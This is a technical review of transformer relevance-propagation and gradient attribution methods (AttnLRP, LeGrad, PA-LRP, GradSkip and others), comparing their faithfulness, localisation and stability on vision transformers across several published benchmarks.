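Achtibat and colleagues observed that AttnLRP's maps for language models were sparse and had no visible noise, while those for ViTs were noisy. They therefore use the epsilon rule for language models, and for ViTs they apply the gamma rule to the convolutional and linear layers outside attention. Adding the gamma rule also more than doubled the faithfulness score of fixed factors on ViT-Base.

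Achtibat and colleagues suggest that language models may avoid the noise of shattered gradients because text consists of discrete symbols, but they did not test this explanation. Resolution could also contribute to the visible difference. A text map shows one score per token, summed over all the entries in the token's vector, so positive and negative noise can cancel. A pixel-level ViT map spreads each patch's relevance over 256 pixels with three colour values each.

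The gamma rule adds a setting that users must tune for each model and dataset. For ViTs, Achtibat and colleagues also describe a version of the softmax rule that keeps only positive terms. It can improve faithfulness further but takes more computation.

AttnLRP needs about as much computation as an ordinary backward pass, but it takes more work to set up because, as Lee and Millan Arias point out, its software requires a modified copy of each supported model. Their DynamicLRP assigns rules to basic operations such as addition and multiplication rather than to whole layers. With rules for 47 operations, it covered 99.92% of the steps in 15 models. On a ViT, its maps were about as faithful as those from the specialised software.

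### LeGrad

Bousselham, Boggust and colleagues (2024), in *LeGrad*, which appeared at the ICCV conference in 2025, use the derivatives of the attention weights without multiplying them by anything. For each layer, LeGrad does the following:

1. Average the layer's tokens and apply the final classifier to the average, which gives a provisional logit for the chosen class.
2. Compute the derivative of this logit with respect to each of the layer's attention weights, and set negative derivatives to zero.
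3. Score each patch by averaging the derivatives for the attention it receives, over all heads and all attending tokens.

LeGrad then averages the patch scores over the layers and rescales them so that the lowest is 0 and the highest is 1.

LeGrad's map therefore measures sensitivity to attention rather than contribution. This helps with a known problem in large ViTs, where a few background patches receive a lot of attention whatever the image shows. Suppose such a patch has an attention weight of 0.6 and a derivative of 0.01, while a patch on the bird has a weight of 0.05 and a derivative of 0.5. CheferCAM multiplies the weight by the derivative, which gives 0.006 for the background and 0.025 for the bird, so the bird scores about four times as high. LeGrad uses only the derivative, so the bird scores fifty times as high.

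Using provisional logits from every layer improved the results more than discarding negative derivatives did. On ViT-L/14, removing the least relevant pixels first gave an area under the curve of 54.5 with both steps, 52.0 when the negative derivatives were kept, and 49.3 when all the derivatives came from the last layer's logit. The smaller ViT-B/16 did best on this test using only a few layers.

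*LeGrad* sets negative derivatives to zero and rescales every map to the range from 0 to 1, so its scores cannot in general satisfy conservation, which requires them to add up to the logit. The paper's supplement nevertheless states that adding up the layers implicitly addresses conservation.

### Relevance for positions

Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (*Revisiting LRP*, NeurIPS 2025) point out that earlier LRP methods discard the relevance of a ViT's position vectors, which breaks conservation. Their method, PA-LRP, uses AttnLRP's rules and splits the relevance of each embedding entry between patch and position with the epsilon rule. If the patch adds 0.3 to an entry, the position adds 0.1, and the entry's relevance is 2, the patch gets 1.5 and the position 0.5.

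Some models instead rotate the queries and keys in every layer by an angle that depends on position. For these models, PA-LRP collects relevance for the rotations in each layer. At the end, it adds up all of each token's positive relevance and discards the negative part, which breaks conservation again. For example, a token whose entries have relevances of 3 and −2 gets a score of 3 instead of 1.

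Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP on DeiT, a family of ViTs that need less training data. The first two tests in the table remove pixels and measure the area under the resulting accuracy curve, for the class the model predicted. The third measures how well the map overlaps the object's outline.

| DeiT size | Least relevant first (higher is better) | Most relevant first (lower is better) | Overlap with object (higher is better) |
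| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Base | 52.2 → 55.0 | 10.8 → 9.9 | 50.1 → 51.4 |
| Small | 50.7 → 53.5 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 50.0 → 51.7 |
| Tiny | 43.8 → 50.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 | 52.9 → 55.9 |

Each cell shows AttnLRP's score and then PA-LRP's. PA-LRP did better throughout except on the smallest model (tiny) when the most relevant pixels were removed first. When the maps explained the correct class instead of the predicted one, PA-LRP did worse on that test for both the tiny and base models.

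Part of the gain may come from discarding negative relevance. Bakish and colleagues tested PA-LRP on the language model Llama 2, where the full method did better than AttnLRP on all four measures. A version without the separate, positive-only sums for each layer did worse than AttnLRP on three of the four.

Maps made from position relevance alone covered more of the object than AttnLRP's maps and were less fragmented. Bakish and colleagues suggest that position captures structure and broader regions. However, each patch has one position vector, which is the same for every photograph. Its relevance can show that the patch's position mattered, but not which pixels in the patch did.

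### GradSkip

Rollout and both of Chefer and colleagues' methods add an identity matrix for the shortcut, whatever the layer does to the image. Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, let the split between attention and shortcut vary. Their method, GradSkip, came out in July 2026. It runs one forward and one backward pass and then passes relevance back through the patch tokens:

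1. Give each token in the last layer a starting relevance. This is the sum of its entries' magnitudes, each multiplied by the magnitude of its derivative, as a share of the total for all tokens.
2. Weight each head by two measures, counted equally. One is how much attention it gives to tokens with large derivatives, and the other is how concentrated its attention is. Heads that score below a quarter of the layer's best head on the first measure get zero for it.
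3. Combine the heads' attention into one matrix, with extra weight on tokens that have large entries.
4. Compare the layer's output with its input, both multiplied by the derivatives, to decide what share β of the relevance goes through attention.
5. Pass back β times the relevance through the attention matrix and leave the remaining 1 − β on the same tokens. Rescale the result to keep the total constant.

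If the multiplied magnitudes add up to 30 for the output and 10 for the input, β is 0.75. Buratti and colleagues say that a layer that changes little sends most of its relevance through the shortcut. But if the layer's output includes the shortcut, the two totals are equal for a layer that changes nothing, so β is 0.5, the same split as in rollout.

Step 1 fails for the same reason as Grad-CAM if it uses the last layer's output in a ViT that classifies from the class token: the derivatives with respect to the patch tokens are all zero there. The program presumably takes the tokens from an earlier point.

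The method rescales relevance at every layer to keep the total at 1, so the total does not reflect the size of the logit. Because the method uses magnitudes, a token that lowered the logit can also score as high as one that raised it.

With a ViT-Base on ImageNet, GradSkip's insertion score minus its deletion score was 0.45, compared with 0.32 for PA-LRP and 0.29 for AttnLRP. The difference fell to 0.37 without the threshold for heads, and to 0.33 when only the concentration of attention determined the head weights. Buratti and colleagues tuned the other methods too, but GradSkip's tuning results for the chosen settings are identical to its scores in the main comparison. They may therefore have tuned and tested it on the same images, which would favour it somewhat.

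### Output and cost

The methods differ in what their scores can express as well as in how they compute them:

| Method | One score per | Negative scores | Conservation | Cost of a map |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Attention rollout | Patch | No | Total is 1, not the logit | Forward pass |
| Transformer Attribution | Patch | No | Only during the LRP pass | 378 GFLOPs |
| CheferCAM | Patch | No | No | 1/21 second |
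| AttnLRP | Pixel | Yes | Yes, if biases count, including the softmax's | 67 GFLOPs |
| LeGrad | Patch | No | No | 1/96 second |
| PA-LRP | Patch | No | Only before it drops negative relevance | 68 GFLOPs |
| GradSkip | Patch | No | Total is 1, not the logit | 69 GFLOPs |

One GFLOP is a billion arithmetic operations. Buratti and colleagues counted the operations and Bousselham and colleagues measured the times, both on a base-sized ViT. The counts and times are not directly comparable because speed also depends on the software and the graphics processor.

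Bousselham and colleagues attribute LeGrad's advantage over CheferCAM to adding up layers instead of multiplying matrices. But multiplying twelve 197 × 197 matrices takes only about 0.2 GFLOPs, a tiny part of the total, so software differences probably matter more.

### Why patch-level maps look clean

Every method in the table except AttnLRP gives one score per patch, or 196 scores for a 224×224-pixel image with 16×16-pixel patches. Like a Grad-CAM map, a map this coarse cannot show pixel noise, and even 196 random scores would look like smooth blobs when enlarged.

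Averaging a pixel-level map over patches also removes most of its noise. Suppose the 256 scores in a patch vary independently around 0.5 with a standard deviation of 8. The noise in each pixel's score is then 16 times larger than the average, but the patch's mean score has a standard deviation of 8/√256 = 0.5. An input-times-gradient map would therefore also look much cleaner if averaged this way, without any change to its formula.

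Setting negative scores to zero changes how noise looks in much the same way as showing only magnitudes. If two heads give a background patch +5 and −5, their average becomes 2.5 instead of 0, and many such patches form an even haze.

Noise between patches remains visible, and resolution does not explain why methods that use the same grid differ. Achtibat and colleagues criticise rollout-based maps for their checkerboard patterns. Bousselham and colleagues observe that CheferCAM often highlights isolated background patches because it multiplies by the attention weights, while LeGrad's maps largely leave those patches out.

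## Do transformer relevance methods give cleaner and more faithful maps than gradients?

On an ordinary ViT, transformer relevance methods have outperformed the gradient map, input-times-gradient and integrated gradients in most published comparisons, often by a wide margin. Their lead over SmoothGrad is smaller and depends on the test. The four comparisons below measure whether a map predicts the effect of removing pixels, whether it falls on the object, and how stable it is. None measures how much neighbouring pixels' scores differ, so it is harder to say whether the maps are cleaner.

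Most of these results come from researchers testing their own methods. Achtibat and colleagues tested AttnLRP, and Wróbel and colleagues tested DAVE. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) describes the backward pass as a game between two players and introduces a method called the Routing Game. The paper comes partly from the same three Berlin institutes as AttnLRP. Nishankar and colleagues tested none of their own methods in their August 2026 benchmark, though they also developed HiLRP.

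### Removing pixels

Achtibat and colleagues ran their removal test on three ViTs, once removing the most relevant pixels first and once the least relevant first. A larger area between the two logit curves is better. The table includes KernelSHAP, a slower method that hides random combinations of image regions and fits a linear model to the results.

| Method | ViT-B/16 | ViT-L/16 | ViT-L/32 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
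| Random scores | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| SmoothGrad | −0.04 | −0.10 | −0.09 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 0.19 | 2.21 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.80 | 1.20 | 0.98 |
| Attention rollout | 1.31 | 1.41 | 1.90 |
| Integrated gradients | 1.54 | 0.96 | 1.45 |
| CheferCAM | 2.60 | 2.86 | 2.69 |
| KernelSHAP | 4.71 | 4.35 | 4.90 |
| Fixed factors, epsilon rule | 2.53 | 4.96 | 4.07 |
| Fixed factors, gamma rule | 6.06 | 6.97 | 5.99 |
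| AttnLRP | 6.19 | 7.17 | 6.06 |

AttnLRP scores about four times as high as integrated gradients on the smallest model and more than seven times as high on ViT-L/16. On ViT-B/16, AttnLRP's lead over CheferCAM comes almost entirely from the gamma rule, since fixed factors score 2.53 with the epsilon rule and 6.06 with the gamma rule. On the two larger models, fixed factors beat CheferCAM even with the epsilon rule, and the gamma rule adds about two more points. The comparison somewhat favours relevance propagation, because Achtibat and colleagues chose the gamma settings with the same kind of removal test. They left out Transformer Attribution because it was numerically unstable.

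SmoothGrad's score of zero is weaker evidence against it than it seems. On ViT-B/16, the area under its curve was 3.63 when the highest-scoring pixels were removed first and 3.58 when they were removed last. Similar areas would be expected if the ranking used signed scores, because one order starts with large positive derivatives, the other starts with large negative ones, and the network is sensitive to both. CheferCAM's area with the highest-scoring pixels removed first was 4.01, so an ordinary deletion test, where lower is better, would have ranked SmoothGrad above CheferCAM.

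*Playing the Network Backward* ranks pixels by the magnitude of their scores, and there SmoothGrad does much better. The study used 565 test images from 50 classes and tuned each method that has adjustable settings on 50 other images. It removed pixels a small group at a time, replacing them with the image's average colour, and recorded the average logit over the first fifth of the removals. In a second test, it removed whole squares of 39 × 39 pixels until none were left. Lower is better in both. These are the results for ViT-B/16, with settings chosen for faithfulness:

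| Method | Single pixels | Squares |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 8.08 | 6.03 |
| Attention rollout | 8.06 | 5.25 |
| Integrated gradients | 7.93 | 5.71 |
| CheferCAM | 7.62 | 5.10 |
| Transformer Attribution | 7.60 | 4.91 |
| DAVE | 7.37 | 5.39 |
| SmoothGrad | 7.02 | 5.03 |
| Routing Game | 6.78 | 4.81 |
| LRP, gamma rule | 6.40 | 4.60 |
| AttnLRP | 6.12 | 4.44 |

AttnLRP comes first in both columns, ahead of the study's own method. The order below it depends on what the test removes. SmoothGrad beats Transformer Attribution when the test removes single pixels but loses to it when the test removes squares. The ranking also changes on ResNet-50, where Grad-CAM is worse than the plain gradient map with single pixels (6.15 against 5.91) and better with squares (4.34 against 5.03). Maps do well when the test removes pieces that match their level of detail. Relevance propagation with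 the gamma rule beat both Grad-CAM and the plain gradient map on ResNet-50, scoring 4.43 with single pixels and 3.93 with squares, so its advantage over gradients isn't limited to transformers.

Nishankar and colleagues' benchmark doesn't reproduce AttnLRP's lead. One of its faithfulness tests replaces 20 random sets of 224 input features and correlates the change in output with the sum of each set's scores. The average correlations for all methods and networks lie between −0.072 and 0.085, with AttnLRP at −0.009 on ViT-B/16 and integrated gradients at 0.012. The methods did not differ consistently in a statistical test.

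This result reflects the test more than the maps. The correlation between two unrelated lists of 20 numbers varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the scores for single images varied by a similar amount, 0.22 to 0.25. Changing 224 features probably alters the output too little to be informative. In a second test, which removes features step by step, AttnLRP scored −0.025, the gradient map −0.050 and integrated gradients 0.016, and the differences between methods were again not significant after correction for multiple tests. The benchmark's description of AttnLRP also doesn't mention the gamma rule, which accounted for most of the difference in Achtibat and colleagues' results for ViT-B/16.

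All these tests feed the network images unlike any it was trained on. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge this, along with the influence of the replacement colour, and use the area between two curves to reduce both problems. The subtraction cancels damage that occurs in both orders, such as that from scattered holes, but not damage that depends on the order. For example, removing the lowest-scoring pixels first leaves a recognisable bird on a plain field if the map's low scores cover the background in large connected pieces, but makes holes in the bird early on if they are scattered.

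A map can also pass a removal test yet depend only loosely on what the network has learned. *Playing the Network Backward* randomised all the weights of the ViT and compared the resulting maps with the original ones. For the basic version of its Routing Game, which is equivalent to an established LRP rule, the magnitudes of the two sets of maps still had a rank correlation of 0.45, the highest of all the methods tested.

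### Finding the right object

Wróbel and colleagues used the grid pointing game with 500 grids of four photographs each, so a random map would score 25%. Their energy pointing game used single photographs and bounding boxes. All figures below are percentages, and the last column is for the energy pointing game.

| Method | Grid, ViT-B | Grid, DeiT-B | Grid, DeiT III-B | Grid, DINO-B | Energy, ViT-B |
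| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Input-times-gradient | 32.7 | 30.3 | 30.0 | 33.3 | 55.3 |
| SmoothGrad | 34.3 | 30.2 | 31.5 | 33.1 | 56.0 |
| Integrated gradients | 39.9 | 36.1 | 31.7 | 37.0 | 58.5 |
| LeGrad | 47.7 | 42.6 | 34.6 | 29.0 | 80.1 |
| Transformer Attribution | 55.0 | 55.5 | 52.3 | 50.0 | 80.8 |
| AttnLRP | 58.4 | 54.6 | 53.8 | 37.5 | 60.8 |
| DAVE | 60.2 | 63.5 | 65.8 | 51.3 | 78.6 |

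The gradient methods barely exceed chance (25%) on the grids. On ViT-B, AttnLRP and DAVE exceed chance by more than twice as much as integrated gradients does. AttnLRP's lead nearly disappears on DINO-B, a ViT that learned its features without labels and was then given a linear classifier.

The methods rank differently on the energy test. AttnLRP drops to just above integrated gradients, while Transformer Attribution and LeGrad rise to the top. Those two give one score per patch, and DAVE, which also does well, averages 50 maps. Input-times-gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and AttnLRP all give pixel scores, and they score between 55% and 61%. Resolution and smoothing seem to affect the ranking as much as the formulas do. A score of 55% may also be no better than chance. The average bounding box in Nishankar and colleagues' images covers 59% of the picture, so if the boxes in the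 energy test are similar in size, input-times-gradient does no better than a uniform grey map.

Changing the network can help more than changing the method. Wróbel and colleagues also tested B-cos ViTs, whose layers push the weights to line up with the input during training. On one of them, plain input-times-gradient scored 55.7% on the grids, about the same as Transformer Attribution on the ordinary ViT-B.

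DAVE did less well when other researchers ran it. In *Playing the Network Backward*, it put 49.1% of its total magnitude on the object in ViT-B/16, compared with 51.7% for SmoothGrad, 61.5% for Transformer Attribution and 64.4% for AttnLRP. The tuning selected a version of DAVE without rotations or shifts, the steps meant to remove the patch grid. The two results don't strictly contradict each other, because the second study counted negative scores as well as positive ones, used exact outlines instead of boxes, and didn't test whether the maps could distinguish classes. Still, DAVE's advantage evidently doesn't hold for every measure of location.

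The Routing Game led this test with 71.1%. Its creators tried 672 settings for it on the ViT, compared with 11 for AttnLRP and one for Transformer Attribution. They chose the settings on separate images, and the same settings gave the best result on Pascal VOC, another photo dataset (45.9%, compared with 41.3% for Transformer Attribution). Overfitting alone therefore does not explain the lead, but the larger search gave the method far more chances to find settings that suit the measure.

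### The August 2026 benchmark

Nishankar and colleagues ran 13 methods on eight networks with the same 1,000 images, explaining the predicted class each time. They took the absolute value of every score and scaled each map from 0 to 1. Their pointing game uses bounding boxes, while the energy version uses the objects' exact outlines. They ran the energy version only for some gradient methods and the two versions of Grad-CAM.

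| Method | Pointing, ResNet-50 | Pointing, ViT-B/16 | Energy, ResNet-50 | Energy, ViT-B/16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random | 0.61 | 0.61 | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Gradient map | 0.82 | 0.65 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.31 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.92 | 0.64 | – | – |
| GradientSHAP | 0.92 | 0.70 | – | – |
| SmoothGrad | 0.97 | 0.85 | 0.46 | 0.40 |
| VarGrad | 0.98 | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.40 |
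| Grad-CAM | 0.98 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.56 |
| Grad-CAM++ | 0.97 | 0.49 | 0.51 | 0.44 |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.64 | – | – |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.83 | – | – |
| Occlusion | 0.95 | 0.76 | – | – |
| RISE | 0.82 | 0.73 | – | – |
| LIME | 0.94 | 0.87 | – | – |

(GradientSHAP is a relative of integrated gradients that uses random baselines and noise. LIME resembles KernelSHAP.)

The plain gradient methods lose nearly all of their advantage over a random point when the network changes from ResNet-50 to ViT-B/16. The energy scores for the gradient map and input-times-gradient also drop, but they stay well above the random score of 0.18. AttnLRP clearly beats all three plain gradient methods on the ViT, but SmoothGrad does slightly better than AttnLRP, and Grad-CAM beats both. Averaging derivatives over noisy copies of the image therefore gains about as much here as a full set of relevance rules.

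The pointing game can't separate good maps from very good ones. Eight of the eleven methods score at least 0.92 on ResNet-50, because the bounding box is large and usually central, so any compact blob near the middle has its peak inside. Grad-CAM scores a perfect 1.00 on three of the transformers, but in the energy version only 51% to 60% of its total falls on the object, and no method in the benchmark exceeds 60%.

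Ties are another weakness of the pointing game. In *Playing the Network Backward*, KernelSHAP had the highest score, 0.961, but it assigns the same value to every pixel in a region, and a map counted as a hit if any of its top pixels fell on the object. When the study instead drew one pixel at random from the top region, KernelSHAP fell below a version of the Routing Game that had scored 0.855.

### Stability

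Both studies also measured max-sensitivity, where a lower value means a more stable map. *Playing the Network Backward* used 50 noisy copies per image, while Nishankar and colleagues used three, so the values are only roughly comparable. The last column uses the settings chosen for location.

| Method | ResNet-50, Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, Nishankar and colleagues | ViT-B/16, *Playing the Network Backward* |
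| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gradient map | 0.77 | 2.69 | 1.29 |
| Input-times-gradient | 0.91 | 3.29 | – |
| Integrated gradients | 0.89 | 1.11 | 1.09 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.24 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.27 | 1.94 | – |
| Attention rollout | – | 0.09 | 0.21 |
| Transformer Attribution | – | – | 1.06 |
| CheferCAM | – | – | 0.53 |
| AttnLRP | – | 0.93 | 0.46 |
| LRP, gamma rule | – | – | 0.30 |

AttnLRP is more stable than the gradient map and integrated gradients in both studies. SmoothGrad is more stable than AttnLRP in one study and less stable in the other. Transformer Attribution is about as unstable as integrated gradients, even though it gives only one score per patch. A coarse map can therefore look clean and still change a lot when the image hardly changes.

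Rollout is the most stable method in the table but one of the least informative. Its maps are nearly flat, and their peaks fall on the object barely more often than a random point does. A method that returned the same uniform map for every image would get a perfect stability score of zero.

Some of the figures depend on the software. When Nishankar and colleagues repeated the measurement on 100 images with their own minimal program, Grad-CAM's score on the ViT was 0.27 instead of 1.94. This gap is larger than most of the differences between methods in the table.

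AttnLRP's clearest practical advantage over the averaging methods is speed. *Playing the Network Backward* reports 0.10 seconds per map for AttnLRP and 1.12 seconds for SmoothGrad with 50 copies. Nishankar and colleagues report 57 milliseconds for AttnLRP and 480 for integrated gradients. Their figure of 21 milliseconds for SmoothGrad seems doubtful, because SmoothGrad averages several gradient maps and they report 32 milliseconds for a single one.

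### Other transformer designs

A method's rank on one network poorly predicts its rank on another. Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods by pointing-game score on each network and compared the rankings for every pair of networks. The average rank correlation was 0.35, where 1 would mean identical rankings and 0 unrelated ones. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2, it was 0.17.

| Network | How attention works | Integrated gradients, pointing | SmoothGrad, pointing | Grad-CAM, pointing | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy |
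| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Swin-B | Within small windows | 0.66 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| PVT-v2 | To a shrunken grid of tokens | 0.64 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 |
| MaxViT-S | Within blocks and across a sparse grid | 0.62 | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 |
| MobileViT-v2 | Combined with convolutions | 0.90 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | Linear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 |
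| EfficientViT-B2 | Linear | 0.90 | 0.92 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 |

Grad-CAM fails on the two EfficientViT models. These use linear attention, which replaces the softmax with a formula whose compute grows only in proportion to the number of tokens. On the larger model, Grad-CAM's peak lands on the object less often than a random point would. VarGrad puts 57% of its total on the object in the same model, so the model does respond to the object. Grad-CAM probably fails because positions in the last layer no longer correspond to positions in the image.

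Nishankar and colleagues suggest that linear attention spreads information over the whole grid. In 20 images, the strength of the last feature maps varied about half as much from place to place as in Swin. This spreading can't be the full explanation, because ordinary attention in ViT-B/16 also connects every pair of patches, and Grad-CAM works on that model.

Grad-CAM++ also fails on ViT-B/16, with a pointing score of 0.49 and a max-sensitivity of 17.2. Its coefficients divide by a sum that can be close to zero, which is consistent with the extreme outliers that Lerma and Lucas found on VGG16. In the repeated measurement, the median max-sensitivity was 2.0, but the value for the worst image was 523.

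The benchmark could test AttnLRP on only one of its seven transformers, because the published software has no rules for the other kinds of attention. The evidence that relevance methods beat gradients therefore comes mainly from plain ViTs. On MobileViT and EfficientViT, integrated gradients already finds the object in 90% of images, which leaves little room for improvement on this measure.

### Comparing maps at the same depth

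Rao and colleagues found that some methods differ little once they use the same layer, and that smoothing the finished maps helped some methods considerably. The transformer comparisons also mix layers. CheferCAM and LeGrad work on patches, Grad-CAM works on late tokens, and input-times-gradient works on pixels. The studies then enlarge the coarse maps to image size, although they could instead average the fine maps down to patches.

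A made-up map shows how much averaging pixel scores within patches can matter. Suppose an object covers 36 of a ViT's 196 patches, or 18% of the image. The scores average 2 on the object and 0 elsewhere, with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation 8 on every pixel. Only 19% of the total absolute score lies on the object, about the same as for a random map. Averaging the 256 pixels in each patch reduces the noise to 0.5 and raises the object's share to 53%, roughly the level of Grad-CAM, with the same method and network.

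Real noise isn't independent from pixel to pixel, so the gain would usually be smaller. A fair test would average every map down to the same 14 × 14 grid and keep the signs until after averaging. None of the four comparisons reports such a test. But resolution can't explain everything, because AttnLRP and input-times-gradient both give pixel scores, and AttnLRP did far better on the grids and in its own removal tests.

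### Location is not faithfulness

A location test assumes that the network uses the object. If a classifier recognises a boat by the water around it, a correct map fails the test and a map that outlines the boat passes. Testing on a grid of several photographs relies less on this assumption, because water in the boat's own tile counts as correct. But the other tiles are still part of the input and can affect the logit. Rao and colleagues therefore modified the networks so that only certain parts of the input could influence a given output, which makes any score outside those parts certainly wrong.

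*Playing the Network Backward* shows that tuning a relevance method for cleaner maps can make them less faithful. Its method, the Routing Game, has a "temperature" setting that controls how strongly relevance concentrates on the largest contributions. In runs that changed only this setting, raising it from 0.3 to 1 lowered the share of the map on the object from 72% to 46%. The version tuned for location put 71% on the object and had an average logit of 7.48 in the pixel-removal test, where lower is better. The version tuned for faithfulness put 55% on the object and had an average logit of 6.78. The paper acknowledges that sharper maps can leave out evidence that the network used outside the object.

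Relevance maps can also be compared with leave-one-out, which removes one input at a time and makes no assumptions about the object. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) reports that relevance scores can differ from leave-one-out results and names two likely causes. One is AttnLRP's rule of splitting relevance equally between two multiplied factors. If a network computes abc as (ab) × c, the rule gives a and b a quarter each and c a half. If it computes a × (bc), a gets the half. The scores change even though the output is the same, so the rule violates implementation invariance.

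The other cause is the softmax. Not propagating relevance through it, as in the fixed-attention methods, brought the scores closer to leave-one-out, especially in middle and late layers. This conflicts with Achtibat and colleagues' argument for propagating through the softmax, and with the two-token example, where fixed attention gave the second token the wrong sign. In Achtibat and colleagues' removal tests on ViTs, the two approaches differed only slightly.

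Leave-one-out can also miss features that the network uses. If the network can recognise a bird from either eye alone, covering one eye changes nothing, so both eyes get a score of zero. A relevance map that marks both eyes would differ from the leave-one-out result but be the better explanation.
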